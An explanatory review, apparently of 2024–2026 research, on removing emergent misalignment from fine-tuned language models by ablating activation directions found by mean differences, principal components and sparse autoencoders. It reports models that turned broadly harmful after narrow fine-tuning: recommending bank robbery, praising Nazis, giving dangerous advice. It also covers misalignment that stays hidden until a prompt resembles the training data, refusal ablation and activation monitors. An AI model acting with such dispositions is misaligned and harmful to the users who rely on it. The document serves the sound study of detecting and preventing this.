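# Sparse autoencoder features for ablating emergent misalignment, compared with principal components and mean differences

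## What is emergent misalignment, and what does ablating a direction do?

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Fine-tuning is further training, on a small specialised dataset, of a model that can already hold a conversation. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may recommend crimes to a person who wants to earn money. Several research groups have reduced the effect by editing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt and producing an answer. They look for a direction in the space of activations that seems to represent the misalignment, then remove or limit the part of the activations that lies along it.

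The effect of ablation depends largely on how one finds the direction. The simplest method subtracts the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much of the variation in the data each explains. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each dictionary entry is a candidate for ablation. Researchers hope that a single entry stands for a single concept, so that removing it takes away the misalignment and little else.

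### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in these examples hadn't asked for vulnerable code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers on subjects far from programming, including praise for Nazis, false answers to factual questions and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, the original model suggested freelance work and selling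 valuables, while the fine-tuned model listed robbing a bank first.

Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One pairs the same requests with secure code, and models fine-tuned on it stay aligned. The other, the educational dataset, keeps the insecure answers and changes only the requests, so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Fine-tuning on the educational dataset produced no broad misalignment in the original evaluation. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that a legitimate purpose accounts for the code without any malice on the assistant's part. If that is right, a model fine-tuned on the insecure data generalizes the apparent intent behind the code to other tasks.

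The educational control has since proved weaker than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the test questions in a classroom framing similar to the one in the training data. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the educational set then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. So the educational framing largely prevents broad misalignment in ordinary conversation, but in at least one model, a context resembling the training data can still bring out misaligned answers.

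Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other fields, with 6,000 generated queries per field. Every set of incorrect advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and matching sets of correct advice caused none. The group attributes the difference between advice and code to how it generated the advice data, not to programming itself.

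Fine-tuning on insecure code produces little emergent misalignment in smaller open models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that 4.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were misaligned after a run on insecure code, compared with 29.2% after training on subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both code datasets and got 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers from the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% from the educational one, the reverse of the expected order. An ablation experiment on a model trained on insecure code would have only a few percentage points of misalignment to remove, so bad advice is more useful training data at this scale.

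### How researchers count misaligned answers

A second language model judges whether an answer is misaligned. In the protocol of Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o reads each question and its answer and gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which a judge may well rate as unaligned. In the judge prompts published by Dubiński and colleagues, the alignment judge can also label an answer as stray Python code or a clear refusal, and those answers are excluded. The coherence judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is right, so a cruel but lucid reply can score 100 for coherence.

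A clumsy ablation damages a model's coherence, so the measured misalignment rate depends on how researchers count incoherent answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 15 are both coherent and misaligned. Discarding the incoherent answers first, as Dubiński and colleagues do, gives a rate of 15 out of 60, or 25%, while keeping them in the denominator gives 15%. A falling rate does not by itself show that a model is becoming less misaligned. In one experiment, Nadaf pushed a model towards misalignment with increasing force, and the measured rate eventually fell even though 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned.

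The rate of misaligned answers also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on 8 selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. On Nadaf's own 83 groups of prompts, one fine-tuned model's rate ranged from zero on some groups to nearly half on others. If one laboratory reported 20% before an intervention and another reported 6% after it, the different questions alone could account for the whole improvement.

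The judge also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and resample incoherent answers instead of dropping them. Their grader is stricter and counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not, for example, a wish for more power. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the usual thresholds of 30 and 50 but replaces the judge's long original prompt with a few lines. Nadaf's judge is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model whose alignment scores take only about ten distinct values, so a threshold of 30 mostly measures how often the judge gave one particular score. Different training data may also produce different kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier observations that insecure code leads towards control-seeking and privacy violations, and incorrect advice towards directly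 harmful recommendations, so it scores eight behaviours separately. Comparisons are therefore reliable only within one study, between an edited model and the same model without the edit.

A model that gives no misaligned answers to the standard questions may still give them to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Their experiment tested diluted training data and did not involve ablation. Ablation could leave misalignment hidden in the same way, and detecting it would require prompts that resemble the training data.

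### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current chat models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps within a layer, for the vector x at position i, as

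x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the vector, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers.

A direction is a unit vector r in this space. The dot product r · x is the component of an activation x along r, a single number that is large when the activation points strongly that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode high-level concepts as directions, so the component along the right r measures how strongly a concept is present. This hypothesis is unproven, and experiments are needed to find out whether misalignment has one such direction, several or none.

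Ablating the direction subtracts that component from the activation:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

After the subtraction r · x′ is zero, since r · r = 1, and everything at right angles to r is as it was. The same operation works for a subspace that several directions span. If the columns of a matrix U are k orthogonal unit vectors, the formula becomes

x′ = x − U Uᵀ x

which subtracts all k components at once. The vectors do have to be orthogonal. Take two unit vectors r₁ and r₂ with a dot product of 0.5, and an activation equal to r₁. Subtracting the two components separately leaves −0.5 r₂, when the correct result is zero, because the overlap has gone twice. Principal components are orthogonal by construction. The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary generally are not, so anyone who ablates several of them together must first compute an orthogonal basis for their span.

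Researchers also have to choose where to apply the formula. Arditi and colleagues apply it in every layer, at every token position, after both of the steps above. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that if the edit acts in only one layer, later layers can write the component back. The paper took a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out everywhere. Unwanted responses fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50 on one half of the data and from 23 to 5 on the other, so the direction carried most of the behaviour but not all of it. The experiment also included a run with a random direction ablated. Every experiment of this type needs such a control, since any interference with a network may change what it does.

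### Zero ablation, mean ablation, steering and penalties

The formulas above set the component to zero, which is natural only if zero means that the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it often does not. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviours in a network is something other than none. They therefore add back the component of a reference point m:

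x′ = x − (r · x) r + (r · m) r

When m is the average activation over some dataset, this is mean ablation. In tests on a recurrent language model, zero ablation led to nonsense, while a version of the corrected formula gave coherent text. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting values to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. These results may not carry over to a chat model, so it seems wise to try both zero and mean ablation.

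Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to every activation:

x′ = x + c r

Steering shifts an activation by the same amount regardless of what it already contained. It can test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. When Nadaf added a four-dimensional subspace to a model that had never undergone the harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while a random vector of equal size had no effect. A negative c shifts the activation in the opposite direction, and Wang and colleagues use this to suppress misalignment with a feature they interpret as a toxic persona. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. OpenAI acknowledges that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", and Wang and colleagues limit its strength so that at most 10% of answers become incoherent.

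A two-dimensional example shows how the three operations differ. Let r = (0.6, 0.8). Activation A = (5, 5) comes from a misaligned answer and has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r. Activation B = (3, −1) comes from an aligned answer and has a component of 1. Their average is (4, 2), with a component of 4. Zero ablation of A subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Mean ablation then adds back 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), which gives (3.2, 2.6). Steering with c = −3 subtracts (1.8, 2.4) from A and happens to give the same result. The results differ for B, because mean ablation raises its component from 1 to 4, while steering lowers it to −2.

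| | Before | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Steering, c = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (misaligned) | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) | (3.2, 2.6) | (3.2, 2.6) |
| Component of A along r | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B (aligned) | (3, −1) | (2.4, −1.8) | (4.8, 1.4) | (1.2, −3.4) |
| Component of B along r | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Both ablations give A and B the same component along r, so later layers can no longer use r to distinguish them. Steering shifts both components by the same amount, which preserves the gap of 6 but takes B's component below zero, to a value the model may never produce by itself. Mean ablation raised the component of B, the aligned activation, from 1 to 4 because the average included a misaligned answer. If B were the reference point instead, A would move to (1.4, 0.2), with a component of 1, and B would stay where it was. An average over aligned answers is therefore the better reference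 for removing misalignment.

A training penalty changes no activation directly. It adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for instance

loss = task loss + λ (r · x)²

averaged over tokens, with λ setting how heavily the component counts. Some variants penalise the change from the original model instead of the component itself. The restraint is soft: training can still end with a sizeable component along r if that fits the examples well enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas a projection leaves no component there for later layers to read.

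### Ablation after fine-tuning and ablation during it

Ablation can be applied at inference, after the harmful fine-tuning is over. The weights stay fixed, and the edit operates each time the model generates text. The projection can instead be applied on every forward pass during fine-tuning, so that the weights change while the direction is unavailable. Layers after the projection receive no component along r. The gradient, which determines how each weight should change, also loses its component along r as it passes back through the projection, so it does not push earlier layers to write along r at that point.

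The case for intervening during training is that a model can fit narrow data in more than one way. It can fit examples of insecure code by learning a specific habit (write vulnerable code when a programming request comes in) or a general disposition (harm the user). Ordinary fine-tuning seems to reach the general solution easily, which brings broad misalignment with it. If a projection removes the direction that carries the general disposition, training still has to reduce the loss on the examples and may produce the specific habit instead. If the narrow behaviour came to rely on the same direction, ablation at inference removes both, and there is no further training in which the model could relearn the habit in another way.

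The intervention should leave the model still writing insecure code, because this narrow task stands in for whatever a developer hoped to teach from imperfect data. Requiring the model to learn the task also rules out a trivial success, since an intervention that stopped the model from learning would prevent all emergent misalignment too.

Nadaf tested removing the same subspace at inference and throughout fine-tuning, on a model that otherwise gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The subspace had four dimensions at each of three layers. Nadaf found it before any harmful fine-tuning, by contrasting the model's activations on identical text under system prompts that described a reckless and a cautious speaker. Projecting it out at inference removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17 to 52%). Projecting it out throughout fine-tuning brought the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out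 a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Blocking the subspace only in the weight updates, with the activations left untouched, made no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). The two fine-tuning experiments trained different sets of weights, so they are not perfectly comparable, but the contrast suggests that projection during fine-tuning works mainly by keeping the component from reaching later layers.

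The model did not retain the narrow task. Its score for following the bad training advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required in advance that it stay within 5 points. Part of the drop comes from the measurement, because the score uses the same alignment judge as the main result, and anything that makes all answers look better will lower it. Giving reckless advice in one field may also be part of the general misaligned disposition, in which case no projection could separate the two. Or the subspace may have been too broad and included the ability to portray any bad character as well as the misalignment. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these two explanations.

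## What do mean-difference and principal-component directions achieve?

Ablating a mean-difference direction has cut emergent misalignment almost to zero in at least one fine-tuned model, and removing a subspace of principal directions during training has kept it from forming in another. Both methods need only a few dozen prompts, access to the activations and some linear algebra, without training another network. But the directions can also capture whatever else changes along with misalignment, such as tone, subject or answer format, and ablation then removes that too.

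### How to compute a mean difference

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model and layer they computed a direction as follows:

1. Collect N prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. Here N was 50, and the medical model had written both answers.
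2. Run the fine-tuned model over each answer and record the residual stream at the chosen layer.
3. Average the recorded vectors over the answer's tokens, which gives hᵢ⁺ for the misaligned answer to prompt i and hᵢ⁻ for the aligned one.
4. Average the differences over all prompts and scale the result to unit length:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

r = d / ‖d‖

Averaging within each answer first gives every pair equal weight, however long its answers are.

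Steering along r at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 of 20 in the financial model, and from 30 to 48 of 80 in the sports model. The samples are small, but the increases suggest that r has some influence on behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir warn that r may encode differences in content or style between the two sets of answers, so they use it to trace which parts of the network contribute to misalignment rather than as a direct measure of it.

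It is also possible to compare two models instead of two sets of answers. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images as well as text, on racially stereotyped remarks about photographs of faces. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and averaged the difference:

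d = (1/N) Σᵢ (h_tuned(xᵢ) − h_original(xᵢ))

This removes the need to collect pairs of answers, but d now contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the narrow task. Subtracting 1.7 d at layer 20 during generation lowered the misalignment score from 70.71 to 50.36 out of 100. The score counts only the worst of three answers to each question. At layer 25, a strength of 1.1 lowered the score to 55.32, but 1.7 lowered it only to 69.09, probably because the stronger steering damaged the model's coherence.

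The mean difference is a stable estimate when data are scarce. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed it separately on each half of a small dataset, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.82. (The cosine is the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Directions fitted by ridge regression distinguished the two kinds of response about as well as the mean differences, but their cosine across the halves was only 0.29. However, a stable direction can still capture traits other than misalignment, such as curtness if the misaligned answers are curt in both halves of the data.

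### A worked example of a mixed direction

Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation by 2 along a misalignment axis and by 1 along an orthogonal style axis, which might represent a confident tone that all the bad advice shared. The mean difference, written as (misalignment, style), is d = (2, 1). Dividing d by its length, √5, gives the unit vector r ≈ (0.894, 0.447).

| Activation | Component along r | After ablating r | Squared length left |
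|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift (2, 1) | 2.24 | (0, 0) | 0% |
| Pure misalignment (1, 0) | 0.89 | (0.2, −0.4) | 20% |
| Pure style (0, 1) | 0.45 | (−0.4, 0.8) | 80% |

Ablation removes the average shift completely, but it removes only 80% of the squared length of a purely misaligned activation. It also removes 20% of the squared length of a purely stylistic one. In general, the share removed is cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and r. If the style shift had been as large as the misalignment shift, both shares would be 50%.

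Ablation can also create components that were absent before. The stylistic activation has a component of 0 along the misalignment axis before ablation and −0.4 after it, so a harmless change of tone now affects any later computation that depends on that axis.

The model's behaviour need not change in proportion to the squared length of its misalignment component. A component of 0.2 left on the misalignment axis may be too weak to produce a harmful answer, so the misalignment rate can fall to zero even when the ablated direction r is impure. A large fall is therefore good evidence that r overlaps with misalignment, but finding out what else the ablation removed requires testing the model's other abilities.

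### Does one direction work across models?

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known ablation of this type. According to Nadaf, taking a mean-difference direction from layer 24 and ablating it at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced them only to 4%. Ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data with other settings. These figures cover only general misalignment and don't show whether the models still performed their narrow tasks.

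Later papers describe the method differently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a mean difference over the activations of a single misaligned model, similar to Haseeb and Tahir's. Nadaf describes a contrast between the fine-tuned model and the model it started from, like Gulati and Raval's. Besides misalignment, the direction may reflect the wording of the answers if it comes from contrasting answers, or any side effect of fine-tuning if it comes from contrasting models.

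Soligo and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different datasets had similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. They concluded that the models converge on a shared representation of misalignment. But all of the models started from the same released model, and Li and colleagues argue that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

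To separate format from content, Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code without changing what it said, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The directions from the two versions had a cosine of 0.46. By the cos² rule, ablating one would remove only about 21% of the other's squared length. By contrast, the directions from medical advice and from a set of unpopular tastes in art and music had a cosine of 0.80. Training on unpopular tastes causes some emergent misalignment, so these two directions may share misalignment, a conversational format, or both. Changing the format also cut misalignment rates by 52.5% on average, so the directions from reformatted data may rest on a weaker signal.

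Li and colleagues reduced the medical model's misalignment by ablating its own direction, but misalignment rose significantly when they instead ablated the direction from the insecure-code model. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, so ablating the second should have had little effect. The rise suggests that the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that restrains misalignment in the medical model, although one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

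### Principal components of the differences

A mean difference reduces all the pairs to one vector, whereas principal component analysis uses the variation among them. It starts from the same differences, δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix D. After subtracting the average row from every row, one factorises the matrix by singular value decomposition:

D = A Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are orthogonal directions in activation space, ranked by the variance they explain. If σⱼ is the j-th number on the diagonal of Σ, the j-th direction explains a share σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the total variance. Ablation uses the first k columns of V as the matrix U in the projection formula x′ = x − U Uᵀ x. Some researchers do not subtract the average row. In that case, the first direction lies close to the mean difference if most of the differences point roughly the same way.

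Principal components can separate axes that a mean difference mixes. Suppose four prompts have differences of (4, 1), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0), in the order (misalignment, style). Their average is (2, 1), as in the earlier example. Subtracting it leaves (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first principal component is the misalignment axis, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and ablating it leaves style unchanged.

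Now suppose the differences are (3, 1), (1, 1), (2, 3) and (2, −1). The average is still (2, 1), but style varies more than misalignment, so the first component is the style axis. Ablating it removes all of the style and none of the misalignment. If fine-tuning raised misalignment by exactly 2 on every prompt, misalignment would have no variance and would not appear among the components. In the cases where misalignment varies, ablating both components would remove it, but would also remove style.

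An experiment on refusal shows that the variance a direction explains can be a poor predictor of its influence on behaviour. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) computed the principal directions of the activation changes that alignment training produces, then ablated the first k of them over a band of layers. Without ablation, the Llama model refused 97% of requests.

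| Directions ablated (k) | Llama, principal | Llama, random | Qwen, principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

In Llama, ablating five principal directions had no more effect than ablating five random ones, and less than ablating only the first three. Refusal collapsed only when 20 directions were ablated. In Qwen, refusal fell steadily as more directions were ablated, and in Gemma, ablating one was enough. The Llama result may reflect several redundant routes to refusal, but the data don't rule out other explanations. Ablating the first few components may therefore not remove a behaviour, and adding another may not help. Ablating more directions also risks removing more of what the model needs. Nadaf reports that in an earlier experiment, ablating the leading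 components during fine-tuning without first interpreting them removed the misalignment but also destroyed performance on the intended task.

### How many dimensions does misalignment occupy?

If misalignment occupies only a few dimensions, ablation can remove it with little damage to the rest of the network. Gulati and Raval decomposed their fine-tuned vision-language model's activations on misaligned answers. They report that the first 10 principal components explain 60 to 70% of the variance, and conclude that misalignment is low-dimensional. But they didn't subtract the original model's activations, so their calculation doesn't isolate misalignment. The leading components may represent general properties of the answers or of the model, which could have been just as concentrated before fine-tuning.

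Nghiem and colleagues measured the change in average activation during fine-tuning in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first principal component explained between 36.9 and 77.9% of the variance in these changes, and the first five explained at least 96.9%, well above matched random baselines. This is better evidence, but with only 12 runs on four datasets per model, a few components could explain most of the variance even if each dataset moved the model in its own direction.

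The main axis of change isn't specific to misalignment either. Nghiem and colleagues projected the activation changes onto seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and found one dominant axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics data moved the activations along the same axis as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Training on harmless advice about extreme sports moved Llama's activations 72% as far as training on dangerous advice did, but led to almost no misaligned answers. Ablating this axis could therefore remove changes that ordinary fine-tuning also makes.

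Principal components were also less useful for detection. A monitor using the first seven components of activation change missed 18.0% of the checkpoints (saved stages of training) at which a model had become dangerous, while one using the seven chosen traits missed 1.8%. The components captured how the model had changed, but much of that change was only weakly related to whether its answers would be harmful.

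### Nadaf's persona subspace

Nadaf's four-dimensional subspaces also come from stacked differences. In contrastive teacher forcing, the unmodified model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that answer twice for comparison, once after a description of a reckless writer and once after a description of a cautious one. Teacher forcing means the experimenter supplies the answer's tokens instead of letting the model generate new ones.

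Subtracting the average activations over the answer gives one difference per question. Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), with varied descriptions of the two writers. The ablation experiments use the top four singular vectors at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Since both passes contain identical answers, the content and style of the answer cannot account for the difference. The system prompts still differ in wording and sometimes in length, so the contrast is imperfect, though cleaner than comparing two different answers.

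The four fields gave similar subspaces, with an average overlap of 0.513 in squared cosines, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. Nadaf also built a style subspace from contrasts such as formal and casual writing. It captured 18.2% of the shared persona subspace, compared with less than 0.2% by chance. Most of the persona subspace is therefore distinct from style as Nadaf measured it, but the 18.2% overlap is close to the 20% in the worked example.

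Projecting this persona subspace out during fine-tuning reduced misalignment to zero. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the model could use every direction when it answered, and it still showed no general misalignment. Misalignment also stayed at or near zero after a second pass through the training data (0.024%, against 25.3% without the projection) and after a switch to advice about extreme sports (0.0%, against 25.9%). The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's normal assistant character, but removing that overlap first did not change the result.

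Removing the random subspace changed almost nothing, but this control is weaker than it looks because four random dimensions out of 5,120 contain on average only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Removing another subspace with a larger share might also have prevented misalignment, but Nadaf did not test this.

Ablating the persona subspace at inference removed only about a third of the misalignment, far less than ablating the direction found by Soligo and colleagues. This doesn't show which method finds better directions, because Soligo and colleagues used a model that was already misaligned and ablated at every layer, while Nadaf used the untouched model and ablated at three layers. The leading vector at each of those three layers was enough to steer the untouched model towards misalignment.

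Blocking the subspace in the weight updates made no difference. It only stops certain matrices from learning to write directly along the subspace. They can still learn to write in other directions, and later layers can convert that output into a component along the subspace. When Nadaf instead kept only the part of each update within the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned, so direct writing can produce some of the effect. Editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed. A persona subspace extracted from the edited model lay about 97% inside the one the edit was supposed to clear.

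None of Nadaf's runs substantially reduced general misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour. When intervening during fine-tuning reduced misalignment, it also impaired the narrow task. Blocking only the weight updates preserved both the task, with a score of 0.819, and the misalignment.

Results from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), summarised by Nadaf, suggest that ablating a persona direction and steering away from it can have opposite effects on misalignment. When they ablated the direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which trains a small set of added weights, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, against 4.4% with a random direction, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training, misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, though this experiment had only one training run per condition. Their explanation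 is that steering pushed the component along the direction below zero and training overcompensated, which projecting it to exactly zero avoids.

The difference in narrow tasks may explain why Drake and Eberstadt's model kept what it had learned and Nadaf's did not. A model can write insecure code without adopting a reckless character, but giving reckless financial advice may require one.

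## Why might sparse autoencoder features isolate misalignment better?

Nadaf's persona subspace may have contained more than misalignment, which would explain why removing it also removed the model's ability to do its narrow task. A single feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might be more specific to misalignment. Superposition, a theory of how networks store concepts, gives a reason to expect this.

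### Superposition

If a network represents concepts as directions, each activation is a weighted sum of them:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the unit direction of concept i, and fᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network represents more concepts than dimensions (d > m), so some of their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m. A network that tolerates a little overlap could therefore represent far more than m concepts.

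The dot product w₁ · x gives f₁ plus interference from every other active concept whose direction overlaps w₁. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. At 80% sparsity it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

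Recovering overlapping concepts takes a nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts in one dimension, x = f₁ − f₂, where each concept is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so ReLU(x) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−x) recovers f₂, except when both concepts are present and cancel out. If p is 5%, these two formulas explain about 95% of the variance of each concept, while the best linear formula explains 50%, however rare the concepts are.

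### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have recorded from the language model. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation:

z = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

Each entry zⱼ is a feature, or latent, and the matching column dⱼ of D is its decoder direction, scaled to unit length. E, D, b and c are learned. The list z is usually much longer than x. In its original form, training minimises

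loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that training settles on a dictionary in which a few entries suffice for each activation. Raising α makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse.

Early SAEs used ReLU as the activation function σ. With ReLU, the penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active, because smaller values incur a smaller penalty. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θⱼ, passing a value unchanged above the threshold and returning zero below it. The largest dictionaries that Shi and colleagues list have 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the 34 million ever activate.

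Nothing in the loss refers to misalignment, or to any other concept. Researchers interpret the features only after training.

### The argument for isolation

The case for ablating SAE features has five steps:

1. A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.
2. The directions of different concepts are therefore not all orthogonal.
3. Principal components must be orthogonal, and they follow variance, so they will generally not match the concepts.
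4. A sparse code can recover the separate concepts even though their directions overlap.
5. Removing one recovered concept therefore does less damage to the others.

The evidence that real models have more concepts than dimensions is indirect. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks but said it was "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the Pythia language models in which three neurons together identified one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. This shows that concepts share neurons, but not that there are more concepts than neurons. We can't infer the number of concepts from the size of a dictionary either, because its designer chooses the size and many entries may overlap.

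The argument can do without the first step, because two directions can overlap in a space with plenty of room. What it needs is an overlap between misalignment and something worth keeping. Crowding alone forces very little. For d unit directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

With 100,000 concepts in the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, this minimum is about 0.014. Projecting out one direction would remove only 0.02% of the squared length of another with that much overlap.

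Trained networks can have much larger overlaps than the minimum. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that interference in toy networks was minimal at low compression and substantial at high compression. Related concepts may also lie close together for reasons other than lack of space. Nadaf found that the persona subspace overlapped with both topic and style. It shared 9.7% of its squared length with a topic subspace, compared with about 0.16% expected by chance. So in at least one model, a structure that controls misalignment overlaps with ordinary properties of text, and projecting out that structure could damage them.

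### Principal components of two overlapping concepts

Suppose misalignment has the direction w₁ = (1, 0) and bluntness has the direction w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. The two vary independently and by the same amount. The variance of the activations along a unit vector v is then proportional to

(v · w₁)² + (v · w₂)²

This is largest along the sum w₁ + w₂, where it equals 1.6, and smallest along the difference w₁ − w₂, where it equals 0.4. Scaled to unit length, the two principal components are (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894). Neither matches the misalignment direction or the bluntness direction. Ablating the first component removes 80% of the squared length of each direction, and ablating the second removes 20% of each, so neither ablation isolates misalignment.

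Equal variance is the worst case. If the standard deviation of misalignment were twice that of bluntness, the first component would lie within about 7° of w₁. Ablating it would remove 98% of misalignment but also 48% of bluntness. Principal components are more useful when researchers can find data in which misalignment varies far more than anything else.

The sparsity penalty favours features that each represent one concept. For example, an activation equal to w₂ is blunt but not misaligned. A dictionary containing w₁ and w₂ can represent it using one feature with a value of 1. A dictionary built from their sum and difference needs two features, with values of 0.894 and 0.447. These add up to 1.341, so the penalty is 34% higher. Over many activations, this difference pushes training towards w₁ and w₂, provided that each concept often appears without the other. If every misaligned answer in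 the training data were blunt and every blunt answer misaligned, a single feature for the combination would have an even lower penalty.

### Projection and setting a feature to zero

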